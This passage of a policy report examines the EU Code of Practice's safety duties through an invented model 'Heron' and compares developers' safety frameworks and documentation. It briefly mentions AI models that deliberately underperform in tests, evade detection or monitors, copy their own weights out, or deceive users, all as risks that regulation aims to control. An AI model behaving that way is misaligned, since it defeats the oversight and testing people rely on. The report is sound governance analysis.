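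| Can people outside Europe learn more than before? | Yes, from fuller safety frameworks and system cards | Little beyond the training-data summaries | Developers were already publishing most of it |
| Who determined what the safety chapter asks for? | Drafters who went beyond industry practice | Drafters who left providers room to do the minimum | Largely the companies, through their example and their lobbying |
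| What would developers do without the EU duties? | Less, in every market | Less for Europe, and the same elsewhere | About the same everywhere |

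## What the Code asks on safety and security, and what developers already did by mid-2025

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments and four appendices. The experts who wrote it assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced ones.

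To see how the chapter works, suppose a signatory is training a model called Heron, which it plans to release on 1 June. Heron, its dates and its test scores are invented, but the duties are those in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

### From the safety framework to the release decision

On 1 March, the developer notifies the Commission that Heron will pass the compute threshold. It then has four weeks to approve a safety framework. The framework sets out when the developer will run quick tests during training, which risk levels it distinguishes, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The developer must also include an estimate of when its models will reach the next level, and explain it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after the launch, the developer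 must review the framework and record any failures to follow it.

The developer then identifies the risks that Heron poses. Four of them are compulsory:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
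- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public mental health or democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. A scenario for Heron might involve a criminal gang using the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them. In risk modelling, the developer traces the steps of that attack and identifies where Heron would make a difference. It can estimate the harm's probability and severity in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", instead of numbers.

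Testers then run a first cyber evaluation, in which Heron solves half of the hacking challenges that take a human expert three hours. But a real attacker might get more out of the model, so the testers give it better tools and use a version trained not to refuse. This version solves half of the challenges that take an expert six hours. The Code requires this kind of effort, called elicitation. Testers must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could achieve, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

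The Code leaves much else open. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that providers have so much discretion over methods, baselines and reporting formats that their biological evaluations are hard to compare.

The developer has to judge Heron's score against risk tiers that it set itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, suggests setting a cyber tier at challenges that take an expert eight hours. The Code does not prescribe that figure, but suppose Heron's developer has adopted it. The developer also needs a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and the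 safeguards may fail. It therefore treats a model as having reached the tier once it can solve five-hour challenges. Heron can solve six-hour challenges, so it counts as having reached the tier.

The developer must reduce the risk to a level its framework treats as acceptable before it develops the model further, uses it internally or releases it. To do so, it might limit Heron's advanced cyber functions to customers whose identity it has checked, then reassess the risk. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.

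The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, its security has to stop a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the attack. It also has to guard against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. The Code lists specific measures, such as encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights, but a developer can substitute others that achieve the same aim. None of this applies to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

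### Outside evaluators, the Model Report and responsibility

Independent evaluators must test Heron, in addition to the developer's own tests, unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. After the launch, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

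The one large exception is that a developer can skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This broadly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no new danger. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper model may therefore have much less to do.

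The developer has to send the AI Office a Model Report by launch day. The report explains why Heron's risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It also describes the tests and their results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and outlines the developer's plans for the model's development over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter one at once. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

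If somebody steals Heron's weights in August, the developer has five days from learning of the theft to report it. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

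Throughout, the developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance that it is adequate. The simplest way to comply is to follow the Code's model structure. Under it, Heron's head of research could manage the risks, but an executive with no role in research or products would monitor them. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that the measure defining these roles still needed clarification, and it offered a checklist.

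### What developers were already doing

A safety team at a leading developer would have been familiar with much of this in July 2025. In the mapping of industry practices mentioned earlier, Stelling and colleagues compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

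That result supports the view that the practice came first, but less strongly than it may seem to. Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents and did not judge whether anyone complied, and a passage can be relevant to a measure but still fall well short of it. The matches also can't be carried over one by one to the final text, which has ten commitments on the subject where the third draft had 16.

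In March 2025, four months before the Code came out, METR checked the published safety policies of twelve companies for nine elements (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The table pairs each element with the closest part of the Code.

| Element | Closest part of the Code | Policies with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measure 4.1 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
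| Security for model weights | Commitment 6 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Commitment 5 | 11 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Measure 4.2 | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | Measure 4.2 | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | Appendix 3.2 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Measure 1.2 | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
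| Accountability | Commitment 8 | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Updating the policy | Measure 1.3 | 12 | None |

Five companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm. Cohere and Nvidia had three each. Every element in the table therefore had several precedents, but developers in general were not already doing these things. xAI's policy, for example, was still a draft and had no conditions for halting deployment, no conditions for halting development, no commitment to full elicitation and no accountability arrangements. xAI accepted all four when it signed the safety chapter. Mistral, another signatory, was not among the twelve companies.

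METR also counts firm and loose promises alike. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, while Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve" putting them on hold. METR counts both as conditions for halting. A written policy also shows what a company intended, which may differ from what its staff did.

Some details of the Code nevertheless appear to come directly from these policies. Anthropic's policy called for checking again, after six months of accumulated improvements, whether a model needed full testing, and Microsoft reassessed its models at least every six months. The Code sets the same interval for updating Model Reports. Anthropic also already kept a change log for its policy. The Code's requirement that testers assume a resourceful attacker closely resembles Anthropic's commitment to test models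 without their safety training and with the tools a realistic attacker would have.

### Where the Code asked for something new

Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation had the least precedent. Only two of the twelve policies METR examined covered persuasion. One was Nvidia's, which had no capability thresholds, and the other was an early version of OpenAI's framework. In April 2025, three months before the Code made the subject compulsory, OpenAI replaced that version with one that did not track persuasion. The new version's tracked categories were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company frameworks with the Code.

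Anthropic had considered highly persuasive AI but left it out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". The Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, so signatories had to devise a threshold for manipulation even if they doubted that anyone knew how to measure it. They can use other criteria only for risks they identify themselves, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

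Measurable tiers were a change for the other risks too. Most companies had thresholds but described them mostly in words. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), neither Anthropic's framework of May 2025 nor OpenAI's of April clearly linked its thresholds to particular tests or scores. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education. Two companies might reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed it. Magic, a small coding company, set a numerical threshold of 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark, but passing it only obliged the company to draw up a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

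Risk modelling is less clear-cut. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that they worked out how a model could lead to catastrophe, but the Future of Life Institute notes that their frameworks gave neither the methods nor the list of scenarios. Meta published threat scenarios but withheld the details of how someone might carry them out. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the definition doesn't include a probability. The companies may well have had fuller unpublished analyses, so the Code may have added only the duty to write them up for a regulator.

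The Code also requires independent evaluators to test a new model unless an exception applies. Companies had mostly treated outside testing as optional, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised less than the Code requires. Google DeepMind said it "may use" external evaluators if it needed their expertise. In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, but in the April 2025 version it said it would bring in third parties when warranted. Anthropic promised to seek advice from outside experts and to commission a review, roughly every year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

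Before the Code, these companies told governments about a model mainly when it crossed a risk threshold, if they promised to tell them at all. Anthropic committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level at the time. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body about such a model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the Code, the regulator receives a report on every model in the systemic-risk tier, including those the developer considers safe. Several companies had already promised to publish summaries of their evaluations, so the public part of this duty was much less new than the confidential part.

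The table below lists the requirements that went furthest beyond what the leading developers had publicly promised by July 2025, and shows who would be able to see a change. The entries on forecasts, access after release and incident deadlines are less certain than the rest because METR did not count them, and a company may have had internal rules that it never published.

| New requirement | Part of the Code | Who could see a change |
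|---|---|---|
| Assess harmful manipulation for every model | Measure 2.1 | The public, in safety frameworks and system cards |
| Set measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks | Measure 4.1 | The public, if the developer publishes its tiers |
| Forecast when models will reach the next tier | Measure 1.1 | The AI Office, and the public if the developer includes the forecast in its published framework |
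| Write risk scenarios and estimate probability and severity | Measures 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4 | Mainly the AI Office |
| Have independent evaluators test new models by default | Appendix 3.5 | The public, if the developer or the evaluators publish |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to less restricted versions | Measure 3.5 | Evaluators, and the public through the selection criteria that developers must publish |
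| Send the regulator a Model Report on each model | Commitment 7 | The AI Office |
| Report serious incidents within fixed deadlines | Measure 9.3 | The AI Office and national authorities |

If the Code changed what the leading developers do, the earliest public signs should appear in the first two rows. A company can add a manipulation threshold to its framework within weeks, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Even an ordinary rule on when to halt a release would be a change for companies such as xAI, which had promised less.

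## Developers' safety frameworks since August 2025

Three signatories have put harmful manipulation into a published safety framework since the duties began. Google did so first, in September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had followed by July 2026. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, rewrote its framework in April 2026 and left manipulation out. None of the three signatories limits its coverage of manipulation to Europe, so on this point the documents largely fit Bradford's theory. But the commitments are weak. OpenAI and Google both call their approach to manipulation exploratory, and OpenAI has set no thresholds for it.

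Other parts of the frameworks have changed in different directions. Anthropic dropped a central promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026. Meta softened its rule for handling its most dangerous models but published more exact test scores than OpenAI or Google did in their frameworks.

### Where the frameworks stood in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company frameworks with the Code dates from November 2025. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers how developers find risks, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers safeguards and security. The Western frameworks in the comparison came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

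The dates of those five documents limit what the comparison can show. OpenAI's was from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final, so the gaps the Institute found in them show where the companies started, not how they responded to it. Only xAI's framework of August and Google's of September came after the duties began. The comparison also predates the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote specifically to meet legal requirements.

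A scoring exercise from the following month, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found the same weaknesses at every developer it covered. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. On loss of control, they mostly described open research questions rather than safeguards. The study also warned that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise without change logs and reasons for each change.

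### OpenAI's document for two laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began. The document is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called that policy "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying its relevant parts to specific legal duties.

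The legal document sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The legal document would therefore cover a model that could help someone cause an accident killing a hundred people, though that harm would not meet the framework's definition.

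For three of the Code's four compulsory risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help that is publicly available anyway, or technical help with known methods of attack | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
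| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the whole process of making a biological one when connected to equipment |
| Loss of control | Handles complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and may escape human control without monitors noticing |

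OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but its public document gives no scores that separate them. It refers to performance levels that the company sets in advance and does not publish. Outside readers therefore can't tell exactly where one tier ends and the next begins, much as in 2025, when most developers described their thresholds in words. OpenAI promises a safety margin and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, but readers can't check that level either.

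OpenAI's section on risk tiers has a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring a model after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That view has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, targeting and audience size, which a test of the model alone would not reveal. But monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release, and the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation as it does for the other three risks. The fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU could contain these tiers, but that is unlikely given how early OpenAI says its work is. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

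Some other parts of OpenAI's framework fall short of the Code or would allow OpenAI to do so. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, whereas the Code makes independent testing the default for new models. The framework applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company. It doesn't forecast when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier, although a public summary under the Code can omit such details.

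The influence of EU law is easiest to see in the rules on reporting. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It lists three reasons for not updating a report, including that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", for which it cites an appendix of the Code.

OpenAI applies the same tiers to models covered by the EU AI Act or California's law, and limits only some of the related duties to Europe. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. The rules on updating Model Reports apply to models subject to the AI Act, and OpenAI's promise to draw up a plan after any lapse refers to the Code. These duties could still affect users elsewhere. If a serious incident leads OpenAI to reassess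 a model for its EU report, the findings will cover the same weights that customers in Brazil or Japan use.

### Anthropic's legal framework and its rewritten voluntary policy

Anthropic had split its commitments in the same way five months earlier. Its December 2025 announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework listed cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control as the risks covered. By July 2026, the company's transparency page also listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have extended the framework in between, or it may have left manipulation out of an announcement that was mainly about SB 53, which does not require developers to address it.

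The voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, where it could carry out sabotage
- automating research in fields such as AI itself

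Anthropic's voluntary policy also has no threshold for cyber offence. Earlier versions covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which are now only in the compliance framework. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would conclude that Anthropic addresses fewer of the Code's risks than it does.

The larger change came with version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. It quoted an executive telling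 TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on all the leading developers. If a careful company stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may be correct, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic partly answers this with commitments that depend on its rivals. For example, if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. In April 2026, Anthropic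 clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3, Anthropic also discloses more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text. An outside reviewer has to examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic also publishes a separate roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets, not hard commitments. The Code requires developers to publish much less.

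GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports and the roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises nobody would keep. It also raises the concern that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything comparable in return.

### Google's single framework

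Google has not published a separate legal document. On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a level for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, keeps this level (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). A model reaches it if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over a series of interactions, substantially enough to make severe harm reasonably likely. Google does not name the contexts or publish a test score.

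Google warns that the level "may be substantially changed over time". A month later, OpenAI used the same words as a caveat about its own approach to manipulation. Developers evidently read each other's frameworks, which fits Crum's picture of companies and regulators learning from one another.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons. Another applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from use inside the company. This brings Google closer to meeting the Code's requirement for loss-of-control tiers, but the level's wording is hard to turn into a test.

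Google also raised the security it recommends for models that reach its levels for weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. It had previously recommended the second security level devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which are also the main threats in the Code's security goal. However, Google may accept weaker security if competitors protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

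*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, judged the update an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and set procedures for escalating problems, but it does not identify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The Code calls for defined responsibilities at each level of the company. The commentary also criticised Google for not specifying when outside experts would take part or what they would see.

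Google's framework doesn't mention the AI Act or the Code, and it has no separate rules for Europe. It also leaves out the Model Reports that Google must submit to the AI Office as a signatory of the Code, so it doesn't fully describe what Google does in Europe.

### Meta's framework outside the Code

Meta renamed and rewrote its framework in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the result "significantly updated and more rigorous". The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* only partly supports this description.

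Meta's framework now lists loss of control, which Meta had left out in 2025, as one of three main risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Manipulation is still absent, and Meta's criteria help explain why. To qualify, a harm has to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Mass manipulation tends to work gradually, and Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. The framework covers large-scale scams as a cyber risk.

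Meta's old rule for a model at the "critical" threshold was "Stop", and the new one is "Develop with Mitigations". For the "high" threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording is milder, but a model can now reach these thresholds more easily, because the main standard has changed from whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. If a model gave a hacker a great deal of help that another company's model could also provide, it would probably have passed the old test because its help was not unique. Under the new test, Meta has to add safeguards and show that they work. Meta may continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, so the framework still contains a condition for halting development.

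Meta also gives figures where OpenAI and Google give descriptions. In its cyber tests, a model gets ten attempts at each challenge in a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves at least 75% of those in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until harder tests are complete. One illustrative standard for biology requires a model to refuse or safely answer a set of dangerous questions at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta may change these figures, and some readers may find 40% low, but publishing them allows readers to challenge them. The Code asks for measurable thresholds, and on the public evidence Meta has come closer to providing them than OpenAI and Google, although it refused to sign the Code and they signed it.

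Meta named the executives responsible for these decisions, added protection for employees who report breaches, and promised to publish a report with each major release. The framework mentions "evolving regulatory requirements" but neither EU nor Californian law, and has no regional limits. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 53 and ten times the AI Act's, though a model trained with less compute can qualify because of its capabilities. But Meta reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if Meta has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it "has been materially undermined". That closely follows the Code's wording on the same duty, but Google's framework has a similar passage, so Meta may have borrowed it from the Code or from a competitor.

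### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

xAI replaced its August 2025 framework within five months. xAI (2025) stated at the start of the new version, dated 30 December, that it complied with California's law, which took effect two days later. It sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control. The next version, from xAI (2026), is dated 30 June, about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. A footnote there attributes some of its terminology to the Code's safety chapter. xAI also groups the behaviour it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

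xAI released each of the three versions of its framework close to a legal date, two European and one Californian, which suggests that the laws may have prompted them. But a footnote on terminology is weak evidence that xAI changed its testing, because a developer can easily adopt the Code's vocabulary without doing so.

Less is public about the other three signatories, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. METR's list of published policies, which it updated to include Google's September 2025 version, includes Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (a separate policy from OpenAI's document of the same name) and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, but nothing from Mistral. Mistral may still have a framework, since signatories don't always have to publish theirs. The list doesn't show any change at Microsoft or Amazon that could be evidence for or against a worldwide effect.

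### A legal minimum beside a voluntary policy

The table compares the newer documents from the four developers whose frameworks differ most clearly in how they treat the law.

| Document | Laws it names | Harmful manipulation | Parts limited to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The AI Act, the Code and SB 53 | Included, without tiers | Some oversight, report updates and plans to correct lapses |
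| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", in Anthropic's description | Included | None that Anthropic describes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | SB 53 | No threshold | None |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | None | One exploratory level | None |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | None | Left out | None |

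No developer in the table says that it tests for a risk only on behalf of Europeans. OpenAI's regional provisions mostly cover which company in the group is responsible and when it has to update a regulator. Some sceptics expect compliance to stay in Europe. The most likely sign of that in a framework would be an EU-only annex on manipulation, and none of these documents has one.

The contrast between signatories and Meta is also clearest on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 but brought the subject back in its legal document, and Anthropic covers it in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary policy. When a company addresses a risk only where it explains its legal duties, those duties are probably the reason. The sample is small, though, and Google has a single framework, so the same comparison can't be made for it.

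A company has practical reasons to keep its voluntary safety framework separate from its legal one. If a regulator can hold the company to what it writes in a legal framework, the company may put its more ambitious or experimental goals elsewhere. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. Having two documents can therefore let a company promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic did with its Risk Reports.

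The GovAI commentary nevertheless considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework. A single document is feasible, as shown by the template from METR (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on existing company policies and is free for any company to reuse. A single framework also makes it harder to leave compliance to the lawyers. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, although safety staff can propose them and board members review the important ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. If the voluntary policy guides the main decisions about a model while another team maintains the legal document, a risk such as manipulation could be covered in the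 legal document but have little effect on a launch.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and withdrew a voluntary promise to hold its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of competitors. It can change the framework whenever its board agrees, but as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice it must still judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before releasing or further developing it. The Code has no exemption for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so this requirement also protects users elsewhere.

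That minimum is only as strict as the level of risk Anthropic chooses to accept. But if the company loosened that level in its legal framework, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office. It had no duty to explain such a change to anyone when its only promise was voluntary.

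## Model cards, system cards and reports to the AI Office

A developer that releases a frontier model in the EU may describe it in three documents. The Model Documentation Form records how the developer built the model and what people may use it for. Regulators can request it, and firms that build on the model receive part of it. The Model Report explains to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is public.

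Neither the Act nor the Code requires a system card, although the Code sometimes calls for a public summary of the Model Report, and a developer could use a system card for that. Outsiders can therefore read only the system card, which EU law controls less than the other documents.

### What the Model Documentation Form contains

Signatories must have the information on the form ready when they place a model on the EU market, but they can record it in their own format. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) specifies who may see it. The AI Office must request the information, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Firms that build on the model should get the information meant for them without asking, and the developer normally has 14 days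 to answer their further questions.

The table shows some of the main fields in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The last column comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which checked what 13 companies had made public about their leading models of May 2025.

| Field | What the AI Office can request | What downstream firms receive | Who had published similar information |
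|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | A general description and the number of parameters to two significant figures | The description and a size range | Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and xAI had not published the full set of basic properties |
| Training compute | The number of operations to two significant figures | Nothing | IBM and Writer |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours to two significant figures, if the developer can estimate them | Nothing | IBM and Writer |
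| Amount of training data | The size to two significant figures | Nothing | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer |
| Data provenance | The types of source, such as web crawling or user data, and how the developer obtained and selected the data | The types of source | Most companies published little, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Intended uses | A description of intended or prohibited uses | The same description | All 13 companies |

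The form covers much more about compute and energy than leading developers publish. IBM and Writer published these figures, but IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million, so they had less to reveal about expensive training runs. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

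Downstream firms don't get the form's compute and energy figures either. A developer can comply fully without telling customers or the public how much energy it used to train a model. Even the AI Office might never see that figure, because the developer only has to provide it on request.

OpenAI publishes its system cards online, but its customer guidance on the AI Act directs EU customers to a special form for requesting model documentation. A software firm in Brazil that builds on the same model can read the system card, but the guidance doesn't offer the firm the documentation. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer limiting its compliance to Europe, although it concerns access to information and not the model itself.

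The form could still become useful outside the EU. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, a statement by a non-profit that took part in the drafting, points out that developers had never agreed on the form or content of model documentation. A standard format makes models easier to compare and could help different countries' rules work together. Once a developer has measured a model's energy use for the EU, it could give the same figure to another government with little extra work, but that government would have to ask for it or the developer would have to volunteer it.

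### Model Reports in practice

The Model Report covers risk in more detail than the form. Besides the test results and reasons for release described earlier, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a comparison of the model's risks with and without safeguards when testers do their best to bring out its capabilities. The developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the developer must justify the omission. It must also tell the AI Office about developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient.

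Developers have commercial reasons to keep such details private, but the Code does not require them to keep the report secret. They can send it through a secure channel or give the AI Office a public link. They can refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, and cover several models in one report if the risk assessments depend on each other. Developers must give the AI Office the text without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

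OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives a rare public account of how a developer handles these reports. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other documents at launch. It treats the Model Report as the same document as the transparency report required by California's SB 53. This suggests that OpenAI uses one assessment for the EU and California laws and for the public system card, so the testing is unlikely to be confined to Europe.

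OpenAI's rule for updating the reports is slightly looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools or access have not changed. OpenAI's equivalent exception requires only that capabilities haven't changed "materially". A model that had become more inclined to deceive its users, but no more capable, could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI might still have to update the report, because it separately promises to do so if it has reasonable grounds to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds.

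Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed. These tests help it decide whether to add safeguards or revise the report.

### What the transparency index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what developers make public. Researchers, mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, give a company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. In the 2025 edition, 34 items cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and compute), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

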